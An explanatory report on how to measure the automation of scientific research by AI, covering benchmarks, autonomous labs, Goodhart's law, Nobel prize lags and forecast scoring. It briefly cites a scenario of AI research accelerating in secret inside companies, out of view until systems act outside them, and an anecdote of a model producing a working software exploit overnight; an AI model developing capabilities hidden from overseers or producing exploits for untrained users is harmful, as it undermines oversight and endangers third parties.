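# Measuring the Automation of Scientific Discovery: Prizes, Forecasts, Benchmarks, Autonomous Laboratories and Adoption

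## What is being measured, and what makes an indicator good?

The automation of scientific discovery is the transfer of research work from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Funders, governments and forecasters want to know how far it has gone, but nobody can measure it directly. They rely instead on indicators, which are observable quantities, such as a test score or a count of published papers, that serve as proxies for it.

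On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the mathematician Frank Calegari (2026) called the release a watershed in the history of mathematics, despite finding many of the papers atrociously written and some of them wrong. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents (models that work through tasks on their own, using software tools). AI companies present such systems as discoverers in their own right, while critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools (MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, 2026).

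Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Research consists of several kinds of work, and a system can excel at one and do none of the others.

### The steps of research

Research can be divided into six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running a test, analysing the data, checking whether the finding holds up, and getting other people to use it. Real projects loop back to earlier steps, since a failed test usually leads researchers to look for a new hypothesis.

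Robin, a system of cooperating AI agents, shows how unevenly AI can enter this sequence. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Some of the agents searched the literature, and Robin used what they found to propose making the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the retina, better at engulfing debris. It then proposed experiments, which people carried out at the bench. Another agent analysed the data, and Robin revised its hypotheses based on the results. This process led to ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that nobody had suggested for this disease. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a follow-up experiment on gene activity pointed to the gene ABCA1 as part of the explanation.

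AI formed the hypothesis, designed the tests and did the analysis, while people picked the disease and handled the cells. The result was only partly checked, because a response in laboratory cells does not show that patients would see better, and use by doctors would require clinical trials, which take years. Ghareeb and Chang write both that Robin fully automates the "key intellectual steps" of science and that the approach is "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions are defensible, but they would give readers quite different ideas of what happened.

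Other systems automate different parts of research. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament, but leaves the laboratory work to others. Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, automates more of the process. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an updated Eve that identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes in a closed loop, with little human intervention.

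The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates AI research systems on a five-level scale, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where routine research needs no human involvement. The important boundary is between L2, where AI executes much of the work but people still verify it, and L3, where ordinary progress no longer depends on that verification. A program that turns an idea into a finished manuscript is therefore still at L2 if a person must decide whether to believe the manuscript. In May 2026 the survey placed the best-known pipelines at L2. Searching, drafting and coding had proved easier to hand over to AI than validating results, abandoning weak ideas and taking responsibility for a claim.

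The difficulty of checking a candidate solution depends on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

AI can automate a step, doing it in a person's place, or augment it, making a person faster or better at it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, does not separate the two cleanly because real workflows mix the contributions of people and machines in complicated ways. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cautions that a generic request to a model can conceal the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the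 answer. As an example, it quotes Anthropic's account of engineers without security training who asked a model to find a software vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

### Capability, use and effect

Most public argument about AI and science mixes up three quantities. *Capability* is what AI systems can do when tested. *Use* is how much research work they do in practice. *Effect* is how much faster knowledge grows as a result. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three for one field, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, and note that most existing data there measure capability.

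Capability, use and effect can each change without the others. A laboratory may ignore a capable system because it fits badly with how the laboratory works. People may also use AI heavily and gain nothing. METR (2026) reports that in a trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 20% longer over their tasks with AI tools than without them. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial still shows that use does not guarantee a benefit. AI may also have a real effect without any visible sign of its use, if researchers do not mention it or a company keeps its discoveries to itself.

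Even when AI does speed up the work it touches, the effect on the whole can be modest. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the arithmetic. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In a hypothetical 100-day project, reading, coding and analysis take 60 days and growing cells takes 40. If AI does the reading, coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if AI does that work instantly, the speedup is only 2.5 times, because the cells still take 40 days to grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds a similar limit across the sciences: AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test.

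Toner and colleagues compare this picture with others in which the slow steps are also automated and progress compounds. They found that the workshop's participants could interpret the same evidence either way, with one expert seeing a bottleneck where another saw a source of future growth. Estimating an effect from a capability score therefore requires an assumption about the steps the score leaves out, and the dispute is usually about that assumption.

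### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator can be judged by its timeliness, validity, noise, coverage of fields and resistance to gaming.

Timeliness is how soon an indicator moves relative to the change of interest. A leading indicator moves before the change, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, as potential leading indicators, because a system must be able to do a task before anyone adopts it for that purpose. Information about what happens inside companies tends to lag. For example, a company might sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it employs. Science prizes lag much further, often by decades. One weakness of leading indicators is that the change they are supposed to precede may never come.

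Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what people say it measures. In September 2026, mathematicians publicly debated whether solved problems are a valid indicator of understanding. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that famous problems had long served as landmarks because a solution reliably signalled new insight, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. But they argued that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI can now produce a solution quickly while the ideas in it remain hard to find. Calegari makes the related argument that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures in and around number theory, would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry.

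Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen argued that what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, has changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs and with arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen may well be right about where mathematics is heading, but the measurement problem remains. If solutions used to come with explanations and now often don't, then a problem solved in 2026 is not the same unit as one solved in 1995, and a graph that adds them up is hard to interpret.

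An indicator's validity also depends on which of the three quantities it is meant to measure. A benchmark may be a good measure of capability but a poor measure of use because, as Chan and colleagues note, real research has vaguer goals, longer time spans and messier feedback than a test.

Noise is movement in an indicator that is unrelated to what the indicator tracks. Small counts are especially prone to it. Suppose mathematicians solve an average of two problems a year from a published list, and the solutions arrive independently. By chance alone, about one year in seven will bring four or more solutions, which could be mistaken for a doubling of the underlying rate. A slope change, meaning a lasting change in the rate at which a series grows, is less likely to arise by chance than a single jump. METR also looks for slope changes in its own data on discoveries, but it does so because companies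 and researchers often announce AI-assisted discoveries whose significance is hard to assess.

The way people collect data can also add noise. When METR began a new trial of programmers in August 2025, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the ones who declined, so the trial likely understated the benefit, and METR judged the signal unreliable.

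An indicator's coverage is the range of fields it represents. METR observes that peers judge most physicists, chemists and biologists qualitatively. Where a single number exists, it is usually for a problem whose solutions are easy to validate, and *AutoResearch AI* finds automation furthest advanced on those problems. Anyone who generalises from the available numbers to all of science is therefore likely to overestimate automation. Within a field, poor records can cause the opposite error by making a real acceleration look smaller.

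An indicator resists gaming if it is hard to raise without raising what it stands for. Counts are easy to game because the person being counted often chooses the unit. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI's October release split 372 results into 719 documents. Counting documents instead of results would almost double the company's apparent output. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians from June 2026, warned policymakers that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, as The Next Web reported.

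### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind gaming is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, and the familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), several central banks had noticed that certain monetary statistics moved with inflation and had begun to use them to guide policy, after which the relationship broke down in most cases.

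*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) analysed more than 120 million papers and concluded that the number of publications was no longer a good metric. Papers had become shorter and far more numerous, and their author lists had grown. Self-citation and longer reference lists had also made citation counts less reliable.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Selection can cause it even when nobody is gaming the measure, because picking the highest scorer out of many means picking partly for luck. Causal intervention means changing the number by a route that bypasses the goal, such as splitting one paper into two. Adversarial behaviour means that someone with other aims deliberately exploits the measure.

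Goodhart's law can apply even when no one cheats. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a score's validity can "wear off". Researchers establish that a score tracks quality in existing systems, but developers then build new systems chiefly to raise the score, and the systems used to validate it no longer represent the field. Something similar can happen when people are evaluated. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, notes that hiring and prize committees have long used publication in prestigious journals as a proxy for a paper's quality, and the quality of papers as a proxy for their author's ability. AI can make these proxies less reliable even when everyone is honest about using it.

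### Who needs indicators, and what errors cost

Funders have to decide which steps of research to pay for. If an indicator detects automation late, they keep paying people for work that machines can do cheaply, while laboratories lack the money to test what the machines propose. If it indicates automation that hasn't happened, funders may cut the training of specialists whom science still needs and who would be slow to replace.

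For governments, a late warning is probably more harmful than a false alarm. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. A false alarm also does harm, because it leads to rules written for a situation that does not exist and makes people less attentive to the next warning.

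AI companies can see their own records, but they too need to know whether human review is keeping up with what their systems produce. If they find out late that it is not, errors get into the next system. They may also remove human reviewers too early if they wrongly believe that automation has succeeded.

Forecasters need an indicator before they can pose a question. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisers first had to define "3X acceleration of progress". An indicator should also be accurate and respond quickly, because otherwise forecasters learn the wrong lesson or wait years to find out whether they were right.

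### The families of indicator

The candidates fall into a handful of families:

- Benchmark scores record how well AI systems do on fixed tasks, some of which imitate research.
- Counts of solved open problems use lists of questions that experts published before anyone knew the answers.
- The output of autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out, consists of the materials, molecules or findings they produce.
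- Adoption is the use of a result by people other than its finders, in a product, a treatment, a standard or later research.
- Paper counts, surveys and company records track how much AI researchers use, and include a set of proposed metrics for AI research itself.
- Total discovery rates follow everything a field finds, whoever or whatever found it, and so pick up automation and augmentation alike.
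- Prizes record what a field's own judges have come to regard as a major discovery.

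## How long do prizes take, and what can they register?

The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine are the best-known record of important scientific work. Committees usually choose the winners after other researchers have spent many years testing the discovery and building on it. The prize lag is the number of years between a discovery's publication and the prize for it.

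Alfred Nobel's will asked for prizes to go to people whose work had benefited humankind "during the preceding year". The committees have met this condition only a few times, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, a news article that Nature first ran in September 2023.

### The growth of the lag

In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) collected the year of every science prize and the year the laureates published the winning work. The committees do not systematically name the publications they reward, so the researchers dated the work from the Nobel Foundation's website where it gave enough detail. Otherwise they searched a laureate's publications for the one they judged most relevant to the prize.

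They then plotted each lag against the year of the award and fitted an exponential curve:

Δ(*t*) = *c* · exp(α*t*)

Here Δ is the lag in years, *t* is the year of the award, *c* is a constant and α is the rate at which the lag grows. A straight line fitted less well. Its errors followed a pattern instead of scattering at random, and when the researchers fitted separate lines to successive periods, the later lines were steeper. The lag was therefore growing faster than linearly. Both models led to much the same broad conclusions.

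The lag's exponential growth rate, α, was 0.012 ± 0.002 a year in physics, 0.008 ± 0.002 in chemistry and 0.008 ± 0.001 in medicine. The doubling time is ln 2/α, so these rates imply that the lag doubles in about 58 years in physics and 87 years in the other two fields. The margin of error in physics allows a doubling time of about 50 to 69 years.

The change is easier to see in the shares of prizes that came quickly or slowly, which Becattini and colleagues also report:

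| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | After more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

In physics, the shares of quick and slow awards almost exactly swapped. Medicine now has the smallest shares of both quick and very slow awards, because 42% of its prizes take between ten and twenty years.

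Scientific American reported that in the decade to 2023 the average lag was 30 years in chemistry, the longest of the three fields, and 26 years in medicine, the shortest. The article also cites an analysis in which the average lag across the sciences had nearly doubled in 60 years. That agrees fairly well with the fitted curves, in which the lag grows over 60 years by a factor of about 2.1 in physics and 1.6 in chemistry and medicine. It is more surprising that the lag was longer in chemistry than in physics, since chemistry's fitted growth is slower, but with only ten prizes per field in a decade, a few very old discoveries can move the average by years.

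The average delay over the whole history of the prizes is much shorter. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* measured from the earliest research that each award honoured and found a mean of about 20 years, with a range from one year to 61 years, the latter in physics. That mean is correct for the period since 1901, but it is a poor predictor of the delay for the next award because it includes the decades when committees were fast.

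### The lags of the 2026 prizes

The three science prizes of October 2026 all honoured work that unfolded in stages, so each has more than one possible lag.

The Nobel Assembly's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) names Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel as laureates for light-gated ion channels and optogenetics, a method of controlling nerve cells with light. Hegemann and Nagel found a protein in a green alga that opens a channel in the cell membrane when blue light strikes it. Deisseroth put the gene for that protein into nerve cells from rats and, in 2005, triggered nerve signals with flashes of light. The method was used in living mice two years later, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026).

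Francis Halzen alone won the 2026 physics prize, for work on IceCube, a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice fitted with light sensors. They detect the faint flashes produced when neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) dates Halzen's proposal to 1988 and the observatory's completion to 2011. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates the first detections of high-energy neutrinos to 2013, and the general idea of watching a large natural body of water or ice to the early 1960s.

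The chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each amino acid. Chemists had long wondered how this preference could arise, since their own reactions gave equal amounts of both forms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) describes three steps towards an answer, taken in 1986, 1995 and 2003.

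| Prize | Milestone | Year | Lag to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Light triggers signals in rat nerve cells | 2005 | 21 years |
| Medicine | The method works in living mice | 2007 | 19 years |
| Physics | Halzen proposes a detector in Antarctic ice | 1988 | 38 years |
| Physics | IceCube is complete | 2011 | 15 years |
| Physics | First detections of high-energy neutrinos | 2013 | 13 years |
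| Chemistry | Kagan produces an unexpectedly large excess of one mirror image | 1986 | 40 years |
| Chemistry | Soai designs a reaction that could yield a single mirror image | 1995 | 31 years |
| Chemistry | Soai achieves a reaction that does | 2003 | 23 years |

The average wait for a prize is 33 years counting from the earliest milestone in each field, and 19 counting from the decisive result (2005, 2013 and 2003). The algal protein must have come before 2005, so the higher average is, if anything, too low. Anyone comparing 2026 with earlier years therefore has to use the same rule for the starting date throughout, or differences in the choice of date will hide the trend.

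The committees took more than ten years whichever of these dates is used, which was the most likely outcome. If the shares from after 1985 still hold, there is about a 63% chance that none of the three prizes in a given year will go to work less than ten years old.

### The wait facing a new discovery

All these lags are measured back from the award, so they give the age of the work that committees are now honouring, not how long a discovery made today will wait for a prize.

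Becattini and colleagues grouped prizes by award year, so later prizes can't change a point already on their graph. Grouping discoveries by publication year would have biased the recent averages downward, because discoveries that hadn't won yet would be missing. For example, a discovery from 2016 that had won by 2026 would have waited at most ten years, so the average for 2016 couldn't exceed ten however slow the committees had become.

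The price is that the graph understates future waits whenever the lag is growing. Take chemistry, with an average lag of 30 years and growth of 0.008 a year, and assume that the committee honours discoveries roughly in order of publication. A discovery made in 2026 will win *w* years from now, when the lag has itself grown to *w*. So

*w* = 30 · exp(0.008*w*),

which gives a wait of about 42 years, until 2068. The trend may well not last that long, and this calculation should not be read as a forecast. But it illustrates how an average lag of 30 years today can be consistent with a much longer wait for today's work. It also covers only discoveries that eventually win, and most good work never does.

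### If AI made half the discoveries

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect on prizes as an indicator of automation. Suppose that from 2026 AI makes half of all prizeworthy discoveries in physics, chemistry and medicine, that the committees treat its discoveries like any others, and that the shares from after 1985 continue to hold.

In October 2036, only prizes for work published in the previous ten years could reflect the change. The expected number of such prizes is 0.15 in physics, 0.18 in chemistry and 0.09 in medicine, or 0.42 in total. AI would have made half of those discoveries, so the expected number of prizes for its work would be 0.21 out of three. There would be about an 80% chance that none of that year's prizes was for a discovery made by AI.

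Counting all the prizes in between helps only slightly. If the quick awards were spread evenly over the first ten years, AI's discoveries would account for about one of the 30 science prizes from 2027 to 2036. In 2046, after two decades in which AI had made half of all major discoveries, they would account for less than a quarter of that year's prizes (about 0.7 of three).

Even if AI made *every* prizeworthy discovery from 2026 on, the expected number of AI discoveries among the 2036 prizes would be only 0.42, and the chance of seeing none would be 63%. A year without one would therefore be the most likely result under complete, half or no automation, so observing such a year would barely help distinguish between them.

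Two of the assumptions could be wrong. Committees might honour a spectacular AI result quickly, or they might take longer than usual to decide who deserves the credit. Prizes would still not be a timely measure of how much research AI does, because even a quick award would show only that AI had made one outstanding discovery and would reveal very little about its share of other research.

### Why the lag is growing

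The lag between a discovery and its prize has grown, and whether a future AI discovery would wait as long as past ones depends on why. Researchers have offered three main explanations: there are fewer breakthroughs, there are too many for the number of prizes, or discoveries take longer to confirm.

Becattini and colleagues favour the first. If a field produces fewer great discoveries, its committee has to look further into the past to find one. They accept that other things have changed, including the number of scientists, the length of their training and how long they live. But they assume that such changes affect all fields about equally, and so would not explain why the delay has grown faster in physics than in medicine. In a second version of the article, *The Nobel Prize delay*, the same six researchers write only that it is "possible" that groundbreaking discoveries in physics are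 becoming rarer (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2014).

The caution seems right, because with the stated margins, growth in physics could be as low as 0.010 a year and growth in medicine as high as 0.009, so there may be little difference to explain. Physics also did not have the longest lag by 2023.

The rival view is that worthy discoveries have formed a queue. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told Scientific American that breakthroughs may be increasing each year while the number of awards cannot keep up. Even a small surplus of discoveries would lengthen the wait considerably. Suppose a field makes *r* prizeworthy discoveries a year and its committee honours *c* of them a year, in order of publication. Each year the publication date of the honoured work moves forward by only *c*/*r* years, so the lag between publication and prize grows by 1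 − *c*/*r* years. If a field made four such discoveries for every three honoured, the lag would grow by a quarter of a year annually and rise from 15 years to 30 in six decades, which is roughly what has happened. The lag would grow faster than linearly only if the surplus itself increased, as it might if the number of scientists rose.

Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues reject the queue explanation for two reasons. First, committees still honour some recent discoveries quickly, such as graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe. A later example is CRISPR, a method for editing genes, for which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the 2020 chemistry prize after eight years. Second, more breakthroughs overall should mean more exceptional ones, and the researchers see no sign of such an increase.

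The quick awards are weaker evidence than they seem, because a committee need not honour discoveries in order. It could reward an exceptional discovery straight away while a growing number of merely excellent ones wait, and the record would then contain both CRISPR after eight years and asymmetric chemistry after forty. Santo Fortunato, one of the six researchers, instead interprets the pattern as a sign that big discoveries have become rarer but still win quickly when they come. Both accounts predict quick awards for the most striking work, so CRISPR's award is not evidence for one over the other. The argument from exceptional discoveries also relies on people today to recognise which recent work will later seem exceptional, and Yin points out that some results are "sleeping beauties" whose importance nobody sees for decades.

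That leaves confirmation. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) examined the 71 separate contributions honoured by the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024. Of these, 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing in nature, such as a particle, or of a new property of one. These 33 discoveries fell into two groups with very different histories.

Theorists had predicted 14 of the 33 before anyone observed them. For these, the median time was 38 years from prediction to observation and 7 years from observation to the prize. For example, theorists described the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, physicists detected the particle in 2012, and the prize came in 2013, 49 years after the theory.

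The other 19 were surprises. Experimenters usually had a correct explanation within about a year of the first observation, but the committee then took a median of 15.5 years to award the prize. Schindler thinks physicists needed that time to decide whether the explanation was right. When Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported a planet orbiting another star in 1995, many astronomers suspected that something else explained the observation, because a planet the size of Jupiter was not supposed to be so close to its star. Mayor and Queloz won the prize in 2019.

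Schindler's figures are the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, at least in physics. They also undermine the assumption behind the first explanation. Testing some predictions in physics requires enormous machines, which causes a delay that medicine may not share, so slower recognition in physics would not have to mean fewer breakthroughs. The figures explain much of the lag's length, but they do not establish that confirmation takes longer than it once did, so why the lag has grown remains an open question.

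Each explanation has a different implication for AI. If breakthroughs have become scarce, a great discovery by an AI system should win a prize quickly. If discoveries wait because they take a long time to confirm, the lag will shrink only where AI also speeds up the experiments and the arguments over what they mean. If there is a queue for prizes, AI will make it longer. In the example of four discoveries for every three honoured, each year's discoveries wait four months longer than those of the year before. If AI doubled the rate of discovery and no prizes were added, they would wait a year and eight months longer, and the prizes would take even longer to reflect the progress of automation.

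### What prizes leave out

Eligibility rules also limit what prizes can register. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* explained in October 2025 that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for Nobel Prizes under the current rules. But Schindler notes that the physics prize cannot go to an institution, to more than three people, or to more than two separate contributions in one year.

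An AI system therefore cannot become a laureate, however good its work. At best, the committee would honour people connected with the discovery and mention the system when explaining the award.

The rule that laureates must be living also keeps some discoveries out of the record. The one recent exception was Ralph Steinman, who was awarded a share of the 2011 medicine prize by a committee that did not know he had died three days before the announcement. Kagan, born in 1930, received the 2026 prize for work published 40 years earlier. If Kagan had died in 2025, the first of the three steps in the citation would have had no laureate.

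Becattini and colleagues project that the average age of new laureates will reach life expectancy by the end of the century. This is a long extrapolation, and the comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because people who have already reached 70 can expect to live longer than the average for the whole population. Still, as the lag between discovery and prize grows, more scientists die before they can receive one, and Fortunato has suggested reconsidering the ban on posthumous awards.

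The limit of three people fits modern research badly. Halzen led an international team of researchers and engineers but is the only laureate for what the team built and discovered. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford University, suggested to Scientific American that the limit may influence which discoveries win, because a committee may pass over a result if it cannot identify three people responsible for it. Choosing three people to credit would be even harder for work done by large groups of AI agents and their human supervisors.

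Committees also tend to honour only one part of a discovery. Among the 33 discoveries in Schindler's analysis, the prize went only to experimenters in 21 cases, only to theorists in eight and to both in four. If AI formed a hypothesis and people tested it, as with Robin and the eye disease, a committee that followed past practice might honour only the experimenters, and the list of laureates would then show no sign of AI's contribution.

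Prizes can also recognise work on AI without AI having discovered anything. Of the 71 contributions in physics, 27 were inventions of instruments or techniques, so committees clearly regard a good tool as a major achievement in itself. In 2024 the physics prize went to pioneers of machine learning, and half of the chemistry prize went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both awards recognised people for creating AI methods, so neither counts as a discovery by AI. They are reasonable evidence that AI has become an important instrument, which is closer to augmentation than to automation.

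Three science prizes a year also make a very noisy series, even ignoring the lag. Five years of prizes, 15 in all, would distinguish only moderately well between a 10% and a 30% AI share of prizewinning discoveries. If an observer takes three or more AI discoveries as a sign of the higher share, there is an 18% chance of a false alarm when the true share is 10%, and a 13% chance of missing the higher share when it is 30%.

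Prizes also have gaps in coverage. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computer science, although AI systems have produced some of their clearest results in those fields. The Millennium Prizes in mathematics instead offer money for solving problems that experts named in advance.

### The case for prizes

Despite these faults, a prize can reflect how useful and influential a discovery has proved, which is hard to capture with faster indicators. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that a winning discovery should be useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. A committee can judge all of this only after other people have taken up the work. Much of the lag is therefore time in which evidence accumulates. Schindler found only one physics prize that was awarded for a new phenomenon before anyone had correctly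 explained it. That was the 1987 prize, given a year after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

Prizes are also hard to game. A company cannot win more of them by splitting its results into more papers, and publicity at the time of an announcement is unlikely to sway a committee decades later.

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, tried to keep this high standard without the wait. In 2016 he proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which asks researchers to build, by 2050, an AI system that can make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The system would have to form hypotheses, plan experiments and analyze data "fully or highly autonomously". In a stricter reading by Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, it would also choose the question.

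The challenge requires a discovery of Nobel quality but not an actual prize, which avoids both the lag and the rule that laureates must be people. It also considers how much of the work the system did by itself, which the prizes do not measure. But someone still has to decide whether a new discovery is worthy without the years of testing and use on which a committee would normally rely. The sooner they decide, the more they depend on expert opinion about the result's future importance.

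Experts disagree about when a system will succeed. Ross King, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and an organiser of the challenge, thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough, but is unsure whether this will take ten years or fifty. Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects a prizeworthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", most probably in materials science or the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Rodriques describes three stages, in which AI first assists with particular tasks, then develops and evaluates its own hypotheses, and finally asks its own questions and runs its own experiments.

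Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees that AI can speed up science but regards talk of a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype. He argues that AI systems know the world only through data and so will struggle to ask fresh questions. Gil thinks that systems would first need to examine and correct their own reasoning, and expects slow progress if funding remains concentrated on language models. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI reported that the 57 AI agents in one study completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time.

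They all spoke in October 2025, and later models have overtaken the agents that Downey's figures describe. The disagreement over choosing questions remains more relevant than the one over execution. An agent that can complete a project on its own may still need a person to decide which project is worth doing. The updated Eve identifies its own questions about yeast, but only within a narrow field that people selected.

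Forecasts of an "AI Nobel" can refer to any of three events: an AI system makes a discovery that later wins, a committee credits AI with a substantial part of a winning discovery, or an AI system becomes a laureate. The third would require a change in the rules, however capable AI becomes. The first could happen decades before the second. If Rodriques is right and the discovery comes in 2030, a typical lag of 26 to 30 years would put the prize between 2056 and 2060, after the deadline of the Nobel Turing Challenge.

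## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Nobody will know for decades whether an AI discovery made today wins a Nobel Prize, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can already be checked. Their record is relevant to choosing an indicator because forecasters, like people who design indicators, must name an observable event or number in advance and later decide whether the event occurred or what the number turned out to be.

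People have forecast AI milestones almost since AI research began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, about the number of colours a map needs. They devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check a long list of cases. In 1996 a program written by William McCune found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra posed in the 1930s. The prediction came true eight years late, 28 years late or later still, depending on how much a computer must do to count as having discovered something.

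### The Brier score

Simon and Newell gave no probability, so their prediction could only be right or wrong. Forecasters now usually state one, and the Brier score measures how far it was from the outcome. For a single question the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

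In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Participants in a 2022 tournament had estimated the chance that this would happen by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) gave it 2.3%, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Their scores on this question are:

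- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to the worst possible. If no AI system had reached the standard, they would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, close to perfect.

A single question can't prove that someone forecasts badly, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. Over many questions, though, the score rewards people for stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

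(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. No forecaster can avoid the *q*(1 − *q*) part. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so questions about very unlikely events flatter everyone who answers them. For this reason, Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

Debating AI progress at length did not necessarily make forecasters more accurate. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who had done so, also estimated the probability that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The description of the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* puts Christiano below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano's Brier score would be at least 0.85. Yudkowsky's would be 0.71 or lower, where lower is better, but a forecast of 16% would still score far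 worse than one of 50%.

### Forecasts several years ahead

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, such as writing a song that reaches the top forty. For each task, the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI being able to do it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, found that AI had publicly done ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

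That result is respectable but less impressive than it looks, because giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' forecasts were right about how many tasks AI would master but only somewhat informative about which ones. They were still better than random on that point, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

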